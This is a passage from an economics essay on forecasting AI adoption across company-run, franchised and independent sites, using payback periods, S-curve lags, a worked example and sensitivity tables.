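4. Give each group a lag, starting from the payback period and checking it against a comparable past case.
5. Add the groups together, weighted by their shares of sites or, for a forecast of output, of sales.
6. Adjust the shares for reallocation, as sites close or change hands.

A forecast should estimate adoption separately for each AI application because, as Castellacci argues, one firm may hold many applications with different adoption costs. Castellacci also expects firms to find it harder to show that an application has paid off when it is meant to raise sales than when it is meant to cut costs. This adds to the franchisee's problem, because royalties already reduce the gain from added sales.

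A forecaster can convert payback periods into waiting times if the cost of adoption is falling. Suppose owners require a payback of T years, the current payback is P years, and the cost falls at a continuous rate g. The wait is then ln(P/T)/g years. If the cost falls 10% a year, g is 0.105, so an owner who faces a seven-year payback and requires 3.5 years will wait 6.6 years.

Past cases supply what the payback leaves out, such as disputes, distrust and slow learning. Often the only evidence is the share of each group that had adopted at one date. If both groups follow S-curves with the same slope b, and their shares are p and q, then:

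lag between the groups = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / b

The October 2026 Census shares are 40.7% for the largest firms and 23.3% for the smallest. With a slope of about 0.69 a year, the formula gives a lag of 1.2 years for the small firms. For voice ordering at Checkers & Rally's, the formula gives a lag of 4.6 years for franchised restaurants, using a slope of 1 and shares of 95% for "every company-run restaurant" and 16% for franchised ones. This lag is rough because the 16% is an inference.

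| Kind of technology | Past case | Gap between faster and slower owners |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription tool | AI use in small and large firms | a little over a year |
| Cheap system, wanted by franchisees | Wingstop's kitchen screens | at least a year from first company-run restaurant to last franchisee |
| Software with an uncertain gain | Checkers & Rally's voice ordering | roughly 4 to 5 years |
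| Cheap system, distrusted by some franchisees | Domino's Pulse | up to 7 years |
| Construction, with a 55% contribution | McDonald's kiosks | about 5 months behind plan, on average |
| Equipment with a size threshold | barcode scanners | after ten years, about 2% of single-store grocers' shops against 14% of others |

The McDonald's figure is small partly because headquarters paid so much, and it measures delay against a plan that already allowed for franchisees. Using it to forecast the spread of a technology that headquarters doesn't subsidize would be a mistake.

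### A worked example

In an imaginary industry, 20% of sites are company-run, 50% are franchised and 30% are independent. Their owners are considering the $200,000 machine from the earlier illustration, which pays for itself in 3.3 years at a company-run site and 4.0 years at a franchised one. The typical independent site has only 60% of a company-run site's sales, so it gains $36,000 a year from the machine instead of $60,000. Its owner also spends $50,000 on choosing and connecting the machine, which brings the payback period to 6.9 years.

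If every owner requires 3.5 years and all these costs fall 10% a year, company-run sites can buy at once, franchisees after 1.3 years and independents after 6.5. Company-run sites still need time for trials and installation, so half of them have the machine by year 2. Payback alone would put the franchisees' midpoint at 3.3 and the independents' at 8.5. The example moves franchisees to year 5, to allow for bargaining and for contracts close to expiry, and rounds the independents to year 9. Each group follows an S-curve with a slope of 1 a year, so the share of all sites with the machine at year t is:

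0.2/(1 + e^−(t − 2)) + 0.5/(1 + e^−(t − 5)) + 0.3/(1 + e^−(t − 9))

| Year | Company-run | Franchised | Independent | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 27% | 1% | 31% |
| 6 | 98% | 73% | 5% | 58% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 95% | 27% | 76% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% | 73% | 92% |

Half of all sites have the machine by year 5.4, and 90% have it by year 9.8. If all sites were company-run, they would reach those levels by years 2.0 and 4.2. Divided ownership delays the halfway point by 3.4 years and the 90% point by 5.6. Year 0 is the end of the first trials, because the curve starts with 12% of company-run sites already having the machine.

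Early figures from such an industry are misleading. Total adoption reaches 10% at about year 1.7, almost entirely because of company-run sites. A forecaster who assumed that all sites followed one curve with the same slope would predict 90% adoption by year 6.0, nearly four years too early.

The slope affects the delay from divided ownership less than one might expect. The *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* forecast uses a slope of 0.85 a year for the leading regions, but its fit to nine years of surveys on AI of all kinds gives only 0.25 and matches the data poorly. At a slope of 0.5, the example's two dates fall at years 5.5 and 11.2, compared with 2.0 and 6.4 for company-run sites alone, so divided ownership delays them by 3.5 and 4.8 years.

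The assumed adoption lags matter more. With midpoints of 3 years for franchisees and 6 for independents, half the sites adopt by year 3.5 and 90% by year 6.9. With midpoints of 7 and 12 years, those dates become years 7.4 and 12.7. Past cases are not precise enough to choose between these, so a forecaster should publish the range. Weighting by sales also changes the result a little, because independents in this example have smaller sites. Half of the industry's sales are at sites with the machine by year 5.0, and 90% by year 9.2.

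### What moves the dates

The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. All the new midpoints are assumptions, chosen to show which part of the curve each change affects.

| Change | Midpoints (company-run, franchised, independent) | Half of sites | 90% of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 9 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Supplier charges by subscription | 2, 3.5, 5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Headquarters makes a large contribution | 2, 3, 9 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
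| Law sets a deadline at year 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Chains buy a third of independents in years 3 to 8 | 2, 5, 9 | 5.1 | 9.2 |

A contribution from headquarters brings the halfway date forward by 1.7 years but barely changes the 90% date, because independents have no headquarters to help them. A legal deadline has nearly the opposite effect, because it mainly speeds up adoption by the owners who would have been last. Policymakers who want a technology everywhere would therefore favor a deadline, while investors who want it in most outlets would favor a contribution.

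The deadline row places the independents' midpoint at the deadline, which is roughly what happened at American fuel pumps. An S-curve with that midpoint and a slope of 1 gives 50% at the deadline and 73% a year later. These figures are close to the 48% and three-quarters in the fuel surveys, though the match is partly luck. A forecaster should also allow for postponements, since the fuel pump deadline was postponed twice.

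Subscriptions help both groups, but franchisees still pay the royalty, so their midpoint remains later than that of company-run sites. In the consolidation row, sites that chains buy adopt AI at the same pace as company-run sites. These purchases cover a tenth of the industry and bring the 90% date forward by only 0.6 years.

### Objections

AI might make its own adoption less expensive for small owners by doing much of the work involved. It could compare products, connect them to the till, move the records and train the staff. This is the practical core of the case for rapid diffusion that Sarma and colleagues describe, and it matters most for independents, whose fixed cost is exactly that work. If AI moved the independents' midpoint from year 9 to year 5, level with franchisees, 90% of sites would have the machine by year 7.0 instead of 9.8. That would still be 2.8 years later than if every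 site were company-run, because of the franchise contract and the price of physical equipment. AI could reduce some of that delay too, for instance by estimating how many sales a machine adds, so that headquarters and franchisees could agree on who should pay. But they would still have to accept the estimate, and one of them would probably own the software that produced it.

This objection is stronger now because AI has advanced since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2025. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. A forecaster who expects self-improving AI should shorten the lag for independents first and the lag for construction last.

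Slow owners may also never adopt AI, because fast ones will take their customers. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argues that bottlenecks inside institutions will prevent a growth explosion from AI. The last part of the title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms replace old ones, which would be a way around those bottlenecks. In the example, company-run sites would have to grow from 20% of the industry to 67% by year 6, with no independents left, for 90% of sites to have the machine by then, a gain of nearly 8 points a year. Restaurants and shops are unlikely to change hands so fast, since a buyer needs money for every site. In bookkeeping or customer support, where a competitor can take on distant clients without opening an office, such fast growth is more plausible,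 and the sixth step of the procedure may matter more than the fourth.

The best-supported objection is that ownership matters little compared with reliability, regulation and trust. Yu and colleagues list three things that govern how fast firms adopt AI: whether models are accurate enough, whether the organization can change, and how large the new risks are. Ownership isn't among them. Large companies with plenty of money are also moving slowly. Yu and colleagues found that in 2025 only 16% of the S&P 500's consumer-services companies, a group that includes hotel and restaurant chains, used AI in production, and none had made it a core part of their business.

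Poor reliability is a good reason not to blame ownership for the low use of AI today, because it would delay every site. In the example, if the machine took four more years to work properly, 90% of all sites would have it by year 13.8 instead of 9.8, and 90% of company-run sites by year 8.2 instead of 4.2. The gap from ownership would still be 5.6 years. It could be smaller in practice, because headquarters and franchisees might use the wait to settle who pays. It would also be smaller if a regulator approved the technology and required it at the same time. The simplest check is to look at company-run sites first. Until they start buying, the forecaster should study the technology, because the franchisees' lag decides the date only after that.

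### Use by workers and changed output

A forecast of how many workers use AI needs different data from a forecast of how much more an industry produces. Ownership has little influence on how many workers use AI, since a waiter can open a chatbot on a phone whoever owns the restaurant, so surveys are a better basis for that forecast than payback periods. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of people used generative AI for work or personal purposes in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, so daily users were about 15% of all people.

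Firms' own plans are useful for forecasting AI use over the next few months. Yu and colleagues report that 19.8% of American firms used AI in late April 2026 and 23.0% expected to within six months. By early October the Census Bureau's figure was 24.6%, so firms had slightly underestimated their adoption.

The step from using AI to producing more output is longer. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds larger effects in experiments than in labor-market data, and attributes the difference to the time organizations need to change. Yu and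 colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee among S&P 500 companies.

An S-curve also predicts output less well than it predicts installations, because a site that has bought a system may use it for one shift a day or for all its work. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is measured.

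The worked example can roughly allow for the time a site needs to reorganize its work after installation. Suppose this takes two years, after which the site produces 5% more with the same staff. The industry's gain in any year is 5% multiplied by the share of sites that had the system two years before. In year 6, 58% of sites have it but only 31% had it in year 4, so output is up by 1.6%. If franchisees install the system on time but cut the training budget, they would need longer than two years, and the forecast should use a longer delay for franchised sites than for company-run ones.
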